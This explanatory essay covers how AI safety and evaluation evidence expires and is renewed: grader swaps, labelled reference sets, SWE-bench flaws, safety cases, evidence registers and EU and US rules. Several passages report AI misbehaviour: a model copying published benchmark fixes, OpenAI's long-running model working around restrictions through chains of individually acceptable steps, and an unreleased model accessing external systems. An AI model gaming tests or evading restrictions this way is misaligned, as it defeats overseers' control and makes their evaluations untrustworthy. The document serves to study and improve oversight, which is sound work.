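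Both methods detect changes, but neither shows whether the model, the hardware or the serving software caused a change, or whether the change matters. They are most useful for deciding when to rerun more expensive tests.

They would also miss some of the problems Anthropic had, because a one-letter request to the API doesn't include Claude Code's system prompt or come from a session that has been idle for an hour. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect. When Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in the log probabilities of hosted models, they required $S$ to be above 1. If 16% of requests went to a faulty server, the average log probability on that server would have to differ by more than 6 for $S$ to reach 1.

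### A new grader on old traces

A change of grader, usually made by the tester, can look like a change in the model. Suppose last year's grader flagged 40 of 1,000 traces from a shop's old refund agent for bad behaviour. The shop has since switched to a new grader, which flags 66 of 1,000 traces from the new agent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the new agent appears worse.

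The shop then runs the new grader on the old traces, and it flags 60 of them. Nothing about the old agent's behaviour has changed, so the grader accounts for the extra 20:

$$66 - 40 = \underbrace{(60 - 40)}_{\text{grader}} + \underbrace{(66 - 60)}_{\text{model}} = 20 + 6.$$

The remaining difference of 6 bad traces per 1,000 has a standard error of about 11, so it is well within sampling error. The two agents may still differ in how well they behave, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 fewer bad traces per 1,000 to 27 more.

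This calculation assumes that the new grader is stricter by the same amount on both agents' traces. To check, the shop should also have the old grader score the new traces. The table shows two possible results.

| | Old agent's traces | New agent's traces, if the graders agree | New agent's traces, if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| New grader | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Difference between graders | +20 | +21 | −4 |

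If the old grader flags 45, both graders find a small rise of 5 or 6, and the shop can be fairly confident that most of the original gap came from the grader. If it flags 70, the old grader finds 30 more bad traces from the new agent than from the old one, while the new grader finds only 6 more. The new agent may make a kind of mistake that the new grader misses, such as promising a refund without issuing it, or the old grader may be misjudging traces because of the new agent's style. To find out, someone has to read the traces on which the graders disagree.

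The shop can make this comparison only while the old grader still works. If the provider is about to withdraw a hosted grader model, the shop should first use it to score some of the new agent's traces. It should also store the grader's instructions and settings with each score, because editing the instructions can change the results as much as replacing the model.

Swapping graders tends to change more verdicts than rerunning the same one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts from the same grader matched 86% of the time at temperature 1, while verdicts from different graders matched 76% of the time. WebJudge's scores for OpenAI's Operator also differed by more than 13 points depending on the model behind the grader.

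### A fixed set of traces with human labels

The crossed comparison shows that the two graders differ, but not which one is right. To find that out, the shop needs a reference set, a fixed collection of traces that people have labelled as good or bad. The shop runs every new version of the grader on this set and compares the results with the labels.

Let $s$ be the share of bad traces that a grader flags and $f$ the share of good traces that it flags by mistake. If the true share of bad traces is $\pi$, the grader flags

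$$s\pi + f(1 - \pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose both graders catch 90% of bad traces, but the new one flags 3% of good traces by mistake and the old one only 1%. The formula gives a true rate of 3.4% for the old agent from both the old grader's 40 flags and the new grader's 60. The 20 extra flags are false alarms, so the new grader is a regression. If it had caught more bad traces instead, the same 20 flags could have been an improvement.

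Because most traces are good, a small increase in the false alarm rate adds many flags. In a reference set with 100 good traces, the old grader would raise about one false alarm and the new one about three, a difference that could easily be chance. Measuring it well takes several hundred good traces. The set also needs plenty of bad traces. Only about one trace in 30 is bad, so a small random sample would not give the shop enough of them to label.

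Developers shouldn't use the reference set to improve the grader's instructions, because the grader could then do well on those traces and badly on others. The labels can also go out of date, for example when the shop lowers its refund limit. And old traces may not contain the mistakes that a new agent makes, so the shop should also label some of the new agent's traces. If it keeps the two sets of results separate, it can see whether the grader grades the old traces differently than before and whether it works on the new ones.

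It is tempting to skip the human labels and trust a verdict when several graders agree. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that language models often make the same mistakes. Among ten graders, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, so together they gave about as much information as

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent graders. The errors of the most accurate models were even more strongly correlated, including those of models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring this made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence didn't support it. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples to estimate each grader's accuracy and find shared mistakes.

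### Graders that are consistent and wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of graders. It covers about 541,000 verdicts from 21 language models on three sets of tasks. In each task, the grader chose the better of two answers.

On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, the best graders agreed with people on about 85% of pairs. Some of this agreement is luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa,

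$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For 85% agreement, kappa was only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer or tie), chance agreement is a third, and the formula gives a kappa of 0.78. Their 85% leaves out the pairs that people judged to be tied, and their kappa probably includes them. So the graders' weakness may lie partly in recognising ties.

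The choice of reference set can hide an improvement or a regression. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and GPT-4o scored 0.309. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A shop that tested a new grader only on easy refunds might see no difference and then get quite different verdicts on complicated refunds.

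An upgrade can also improve one thing and make another worse. Norman and colleagues tested for *position bias*, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, by showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o: one position won about 58% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. But the researchers had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning to make the models comparable, so it might be less biased in normal use.

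Repeating a test doesn't reveal a grader's position bias. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it saw the same pair again, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one position 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same combination in a milder form. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend that testers repeat each verdict at least three times and also swap the order of answers, correct for chance agreement and use at least two sets of tasks.

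Norman and colleagues also found almost no preference for longer answers, but this result is less certain. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found such a preference in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as graders, and almost no position bias. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and warn that others could give different results. They also ran all their tests within five weeks, so they couldn't measure whether hosted graders change over time. A team could check this for its own grader by rerunning its reference set every month.

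### What stored traces revealed about SWE-bench

Sometimes the model, the service and the grader's software all work as intended, but the benchmark itself is faulty. SWE-bench gives an agent a description of a real bug and a copy of the project's code. OpenAI explains that hidden tests then check whether the agent's edit fixes the bug without breaking anything else. The developers of these public projects fixed the bugs long ago, so an agent may be able to find the solution instead of working it out.

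Only the trace shows whether a model copied a fix or worked it out itself, because either kind can pass the hidden tests. In 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, examined traces from coding benchmarks. In 57% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. The test computer can also reveal the solution without such a search. For a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, the computer had a copy of jq from after the fix, from which an agent could learn that a fix existed.

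A team can re-grade its old traces by searching them for commands that open later versions of the code or the project's website. Suppose an agent solved 80% of the tasks and looked up the fix in half of those. Without looking up fixes, it would have solved between 40% and 80% of the tasks, since it might have solved some of the ones it looked up anyway. To narrow that range, the team has to rerun the agent without access to the internet or later versions of the code.

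An archive can also show that the grader is wrong. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, a 500-task version of SWE-bench that it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

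That is about 82 of the 500 tasks. If no agent could pass a faulty test, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the limit. The review covered the tasks most likely to have faults, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest, though some of those may be faulty too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the benchmark itself, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed". Epoch AI also made major changes to its agent software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month differ in the software used as well as the models.

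OpenAI's other reason was that models may have been trained on the tasks and their solutions. A faulty test that requires a detail missing from the bug report will reject most correct solutions, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass. A higher score may then mean that a model has memorized more fixes. OpenAI recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Teams that stored the code their agents wrote can run repaired tests on it without rerunning the models, and credit correct solutions that the old tests rejected. They can't correct for memorized fixes this way, because an agent that remembers a fix may leave much the same trace as one that works it out.

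## When safety evidence expires and how it is renewed

Developers use test results to argue that a system is safe enough to release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. For the refund agent, the claim might be that it pays the wrong amount in fewer than 1% of cases. The evidence might be 1,000 graded traces, two of which show a wrong payment. The argument would explain why those traces are a good guide to what the agent will do next month.

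If the shop replaces the model next week, the traces are still an accurate record of what the old agent did, but they no longer support the claim about next month. Evidence *expires* when it stops supporting the claim the developer collected it for.

### Finding the evidence that a change affects

Engineers who build vehicles and other dangerous machines have traditionally looked for expired evidence by hand. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed automating part of this work. In their method, each item of evidence has a version number and an *input manifest*, a list of everything that went into producing it:

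$$m = \{(a_1, v_1), \dots, (a_n, v_n)\}.$$

Here $a_i$ is an input, such as a design document, and $v_i$ is its version. If a newer version of any input exists, software flags the evidence as out of date. It can also flag an argument that cites two different versions of the same evidence.

One example is a system that monitors the fuel level in heavy road vehicles, which can lose steering and braking if the engine stops. Engineers had shown that the five parts of its program couldn't block one another. Suppose a colleague merges two of these parts and labels the new design version 1.1. The manifest of the old analysis lists an earlier version, so the software that tracks the safety evidence flags the analysis for the engineers to repeat. It also flags claims that mention the old design, because they may refer to parts that no longer exist.

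Some inputs are indirect. A durability test of a component might feed into a study of how each part can fail, which feeds into a study of how the whole vehicle can fail. The vehicle study's manifest doesn't list the durability test, so the software has to trace it through the part study.

A flag is only a reason to check, since the change may not matter. The method also misses any change without a version number. Jaradat and Graydon hadn't yet built or tested it, and they note that comparing versions is an old idea in programming. Unnumbered changes are a serious problem for AI systems. Many applications depend on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that the company can update it without telling anyone.

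### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues describe a reusable outline for such systems, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. The main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support it:

- The developer followed a set procedure for making the change and can undo it.
- The new version is not significantly worse than the previous one on safety benchmarks.
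- Measurements from real use stay within limits that the developer chose in advance.
- A record shows that somebody checked and approved the updated safety case.

Each piece of evidence carries a date and an automatic link to the version it came from.

The second condition is too easy to meet. Suppose the shop runs the old and new refund agents on 200 separate tasks each, and the true success rate has dropped from 80% to 75%. A standard significance test would detect the drop only about 22% of the time. The rest of the time, the shop could truthfully write that it had found no significant degradation.

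It is better to require *non-inferiority*, which in statistics means evidence that any drop is smaller than a chosen limit. Lee and colleagues use this stricter condition in another of their patterns, but it needs more data. Even if both agents scored 80% on their 200 tasks, the shop could rule out, with 95% confidence, only drops of more than about 6.6 percentage points.

Small losses can also add up. If the shop accepts any update that loses less than 2 points, ten updates that lose 1.5 points each will all pass, and the agent will end up 15 points worse. The shop would catch this if it compared each version with a fixed older one as well as with the one just before it.

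An update may invalidate only one of the figures in a comparison. In Lee and colleagues' case study, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who review bids for government contracts. In trials with 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs made up of a person and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. If the government switches to a newer model, the 2.8% figure expires. The 3.0% figure is still usable because no model was involved. It would expire only if the scoring rules, the kind of bids or perhaps the reviewers changed.

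A developer can also argue that a new system is safe because it resembles an old one that proved safe. This argument gets weaker the more the two systems differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think the newer ones are unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment. But it also assesses the new models themselves, and lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations. Old evidence seems reasonable as a supplement to such an assessment, but much weaker on its own.

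### An evidence register for the refund agent

Suppose the shop lists its evidence in a register. One of the four items is the result of a *red-team* test, in which people deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Re-graded archive | The agent skips the identity check in 3% of refunds. | The model, prompt and tools in the traces; the grader |
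| Full-replay code test | The payment module turns a recorded refund call into the right request. | The module's code; the format of the refund tool's calls |
| Prefix-replay forecast | The agent's model will falsely report a refund in 0.5% of conversations. | The model; the prompt; the recorded conversations and tool answers; the replay software; the grader |
| Live red-team result | Five testers failed in a week to get more than the refund limit. | The model; the prompt; the live tools; the testers' skill and methods |

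The red team's success is measured from the payment database rather than by a grader. The next table shows what happens to each item when the shop changes one thing.

| Evidence | New model | New prompt | New refund tool | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-graded archive | Expires | Expires | Expires | Re-grade the traces |
| Full-replay code test | Still valid | Still valid | Expires | Still valid |
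| Prefix-replay forecast | Expires | Expires | Expires | Re-grade the responses |
| Live red-team result | Expires | Expires | Expires | Still valid |

A new model invalidates everything except the code test. A new grader takes much less work, because the shop can rescore the stored traces and responses without running the agent again. It should first check the grader on traces that people have labelled. A new refund tool is the most disruptive change, since it affects all four items, even if the team considers it a minor edit.

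"Expires" in the table refers only to claims about the current agent. After the model changes, the shop can still use the 3% from the re-graded archive as a baseline for the new model.

A forecast can also expire when an indirect input changes. The forecast depends on the grader, and the shop's estimate of the grader's accuracy depends on the labelled traces. If the shop lowers its refund limit from 50 dollars to 30, some of those labels become wrong. The accuracy estimate then expires, and so does the forecast, even though the model, prompt, tool and grader have not changed.

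A version change alone is a crude sign that evidence has expired. If the shop corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, the register marks three items as expired, even though repeating a week of red-teaming would probably be a waste. An engineer should be able to overrule the flag and write down why. But if the shop edits its prompt every week, engineers may start overruling flags without reading the changes, much as some programmers accept new test snapshots without checking them.

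The shop can reduce this problem by basing its most important claims on the parts that change least. Jaradat and Graydon mention structuring the argument so that a predictable change affects as little of it as possible. For example, the shop could set a hard refund limit of 50 dollars per order in the payment module and test it with amounts around that limit. The claim that no order is refunded more than 50 dollars would still be supported after the model or prompt changed, whereas a claim based on the red-team result would not. The code test can't replace the other evidence, because a refund of 45 dollars can also be wrong.

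Red-team results can expire even when the developer changes nothing, because attackers find new methods, so the results apply to a period as well as a version. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company built and compared with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The bounties tested its biological weapons classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests, between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anthropic considers the system to have met its goal of finding at least as much as all the bounty participants together. If so, the system should make this kind of evidence much cheaper to renew whenever the classifiers change, although it may also need updating as people invent new attacks.

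### Three triggers for renewal

A register shows which items to renew after a known change. The shop also needs a rule for when to check them, which can be based on a date, a list of changes or a comparison with live results.

Dates are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see whether a team has missed one. But the team has to repeat the tests even if nothing has changed, and a deadline can lead to hurried work. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. It said the delay had improved the quality of the evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing them. But longer intervals leave more time for unnoticed changes, as with re-recording web responses.

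Tying renewal to a list of named changes focuses the work where it is needed. For example, the shop might repeat its red-teaming whenever it changes the model or the refund tool. This takes little work in quiet periods but a lot when developers make frequent changes, many of them harmless. It also misses any change that isn't on the list or that nobody reports, such as a provider's silent update or a shift in what customers ask for.

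An assumption can also be false for some time before anyone notices. As Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological weapons classifiers had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted 11 months, and the company downgraded a verdict from its February report. Evidence that a classifier resists attacks doesn't apply to conversations that never pass through it. Comparing versions wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the classifier could have stayed the same, so somebody had to check that it was switched on.

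The third trigger is disagreement between the record and a small live sample. Suppose the register gives an error rate of 2%. Each week, the shop grades 100 new conversations and investigates if at least six contain an error. If the true rate is still 2%, chance alone triggers an investigation in about 1.5% of weeks, or slightly less than once a year. If the rate doubles to 4%, the shop has a 21% chance of noticing each week, so detection takes nearly five weeks on average.

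Grading weekly samples of conversations can catch changes that nobody recorded, but the shop has to pay for the grading and investigate false alarms. An alarm also doesn't show what caused the difference. Small samples are almost useless for detecting rare failures. Suppose a dangerous error rises from one in 100,000 conversations to one in 10,000. A year of weekly samples covers 5,200 conversations, and there is a 59% chance that none of them contains the error.

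The three triggers work best together. A weekly sample can catch large unrecorded changes, named changes can prompt the more expensive tests, and a fixed date can limit how old any result gets. The shop still needs tests designed to find rare and serious failures.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Incidents are especially important named changes because they can show that the existing tests were inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods, and let some employees use it under monitoring. The model sometimes worked around restrictions that earlier models had stayed within, which OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

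Part of the problem was that many safety controls check one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something its users would never have approved. If OpenAI had kept a register like the shop's, "runs are short" would have belonged in it as an assumption behind the older evaluations. Those evaluations could have remained accurate for short tasks while becoming a poor guide to long ones.

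OpenAI paused access to the model and renewed its evidence in several steps. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The company also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had not seen any serious circumvention of the safeguards.

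The replay is good evidence that the new monitor recognises failures like the known ones, but weaker evidence about how much safer the model has become. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, because its output is partly random and the environments aren't perfect copies. If a model misbehaved once in each of ten environments but would do so again in only half of them, a replay would show five failures instead of ten even with no new safeguards. Replaying each environment several times with the old safeguards, as a control, would separate this effect from a real improvement.

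Tests based on past incidents also have a limited range. OpenAI found that improving results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. But once a developer has trained a model to do well on certain incidents, a good score on them is less informative, so it would be sensible to reserve some incidents only for testing. The next kind of failure may differ from past ones, which is why OpenAI also relies on limited releases, monitoring and the ability to stop.

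Incidents can also change a broader judgement of risk. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a category of risk that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

### The EU's code of practice

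The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Companies can use the voluntary code of practice to show compliance, but following it isn't conclusive proof. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with these risks.

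A company that follows the code carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Although the code doesn't define a test for this phrase, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would stop being valid.

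The company has to update the report if it has good reason to think that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The code gives several examples:

- One of the conditions in the report has come true.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People are using the model in a substantially different way.
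- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments have cast doubt on the old tests, or test methods have improved substantially.

The last example is stricter than comparing versions, because a better way of testing for dangerous abilities can make an old result out of date even if the model, prompt, tools and grader are all unchanged. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change.

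*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also sets deadlines. A company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The company must also review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for factors such as later improvements in the model and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company that had compared its earlier forecasts with real use, as OpenAI did, would have a much better basis for choosing that margin.

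The terms for "similarly safe or safer" models come closest to a rule for inheriting evidence. The company first chooses a *safe reference model* that it knows well. Either this model was on the market before the code appeared, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result. There must also be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

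1. The company foresees no substantially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would be likely to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies is exempt from some requirements, including tests by outside evaluators. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

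The benchmark condition needs its margin for error. If two equally capable models take six benchmarks with independent random errors, the new model has about a 50% chance of scoring lower on each, but only about a 1.6% chance of scoring lower on all six. A wide margin solves this but could let a more dangerous model through. The company can make the comparison more precise by running each benchmark several times, and it should rerun the reference model instead of relying on archived scores.

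The third condition depends on how well the company has searched for differences. A model can have the same abilities as its predecessor but use them differently, and a company that hasn't looked for such differences may not know of any. Replaying old conversations with both models could help find them.

The rules for reference models probably also limit gradual drift, in which each model serves as the reference for the next and small increases in ability add up. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it doesn't seem to qualify.

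The code has no specific rule on replaying or re-grading recorded traces. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, which favours recordings. But evaluations must also predict behaviour outside the test, and this can be a reason not to use them. Test conditions should also match the expected use of the model, including the tools it can access. A company that relies on recorded tool answers would therefore have to show that they are realistic enough for the risk in question.

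The code requires the report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples help a reader understand how a test works, but if 2% of runs contain a failure, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including one. Companies must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model's release. This requirement doesn't clearly cover every trace, so a company could meet it and still be unable to re-grade its old tests.

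### Company policies and American laws

AI companies' voluntary policies have similar triggers but leave more to the companies' judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

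The policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. One set of evidence could then support claims about several models, but the policy doesn't define how similar they must be. Its sections on risk reports have no rule about reusing recorded traces, but they require each new report to discuss notable changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the last one, including temporary lapses. This lets Anthropic correct the previous report.

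OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for systems that reach High. An old result that puts a model below High is therefore useful only if later training or new tools couldn't have raised it to High. The policies can also go out of date. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of this framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests.

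In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as computing, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The three-month interval could prompt a new test of a model that had improved a lot with little extra computing.

American state laws are binding, but they mostly regulate what companies must publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They also have to publish a report, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers have a lot of freedom to decide which modifications are substantial, but their framework has to explain how they decide. SB 53 sets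 no conditions for replaying or re-grading old traces.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers SB 53 and the EU's rules. It applies to released models and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, to some internal use. Including internal use matters for cases like the long-running model, whose failures appeared before any public release.

New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a register could pick an item, look up the versions it depends on and check whether the company still runs them. This would be harder if the company had stored only its final scores.

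### Why some old tests should stay the same

If a developer replaces every test as soon as it goes out of date, nobody can tell whether the system has improved. Suppose the shop replaces its old test with a harder one at the same time as it changes the model, and runs all four combinations:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 60% |
| New model | 84% | 70% |

The new model is better on both tests. But if the shop had run only the old model on the old test and the new model on the new one, it would have seen a drop from 80% to 70%. To avoid this, it should run both tests on both models before the old model becomes unavailable. For a similar reason, OpenAI couldn't check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after it changed its replay software.

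An unchanged test can also reveal slow decline, such as a loss of 1.5 points with every update. For this purpose, recorded tool answers can be better than live ones, even if out of date, because they don't change between versions of the agent. The shop should also freeze the grader and the agent software where it can.

Once the best models score nearly 100% on a test, it can still detect a decline but not further improvement. Models may also have memorised an old test's answers, as OpenAI suspected with SWE-bench Verified, and customers' requests may have changed since the test was written.

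The shop could therefore keep a small private set of old tests for comparing versions, and a second set that it renews from recent conversations and incidents. In its register, the shop would list the old set only as evidence that the new agent does at least as well as earlier ones on those tasks. It would base the claim that the agent is safe to release on the second set and on live tests of the current model, prompt and tools.
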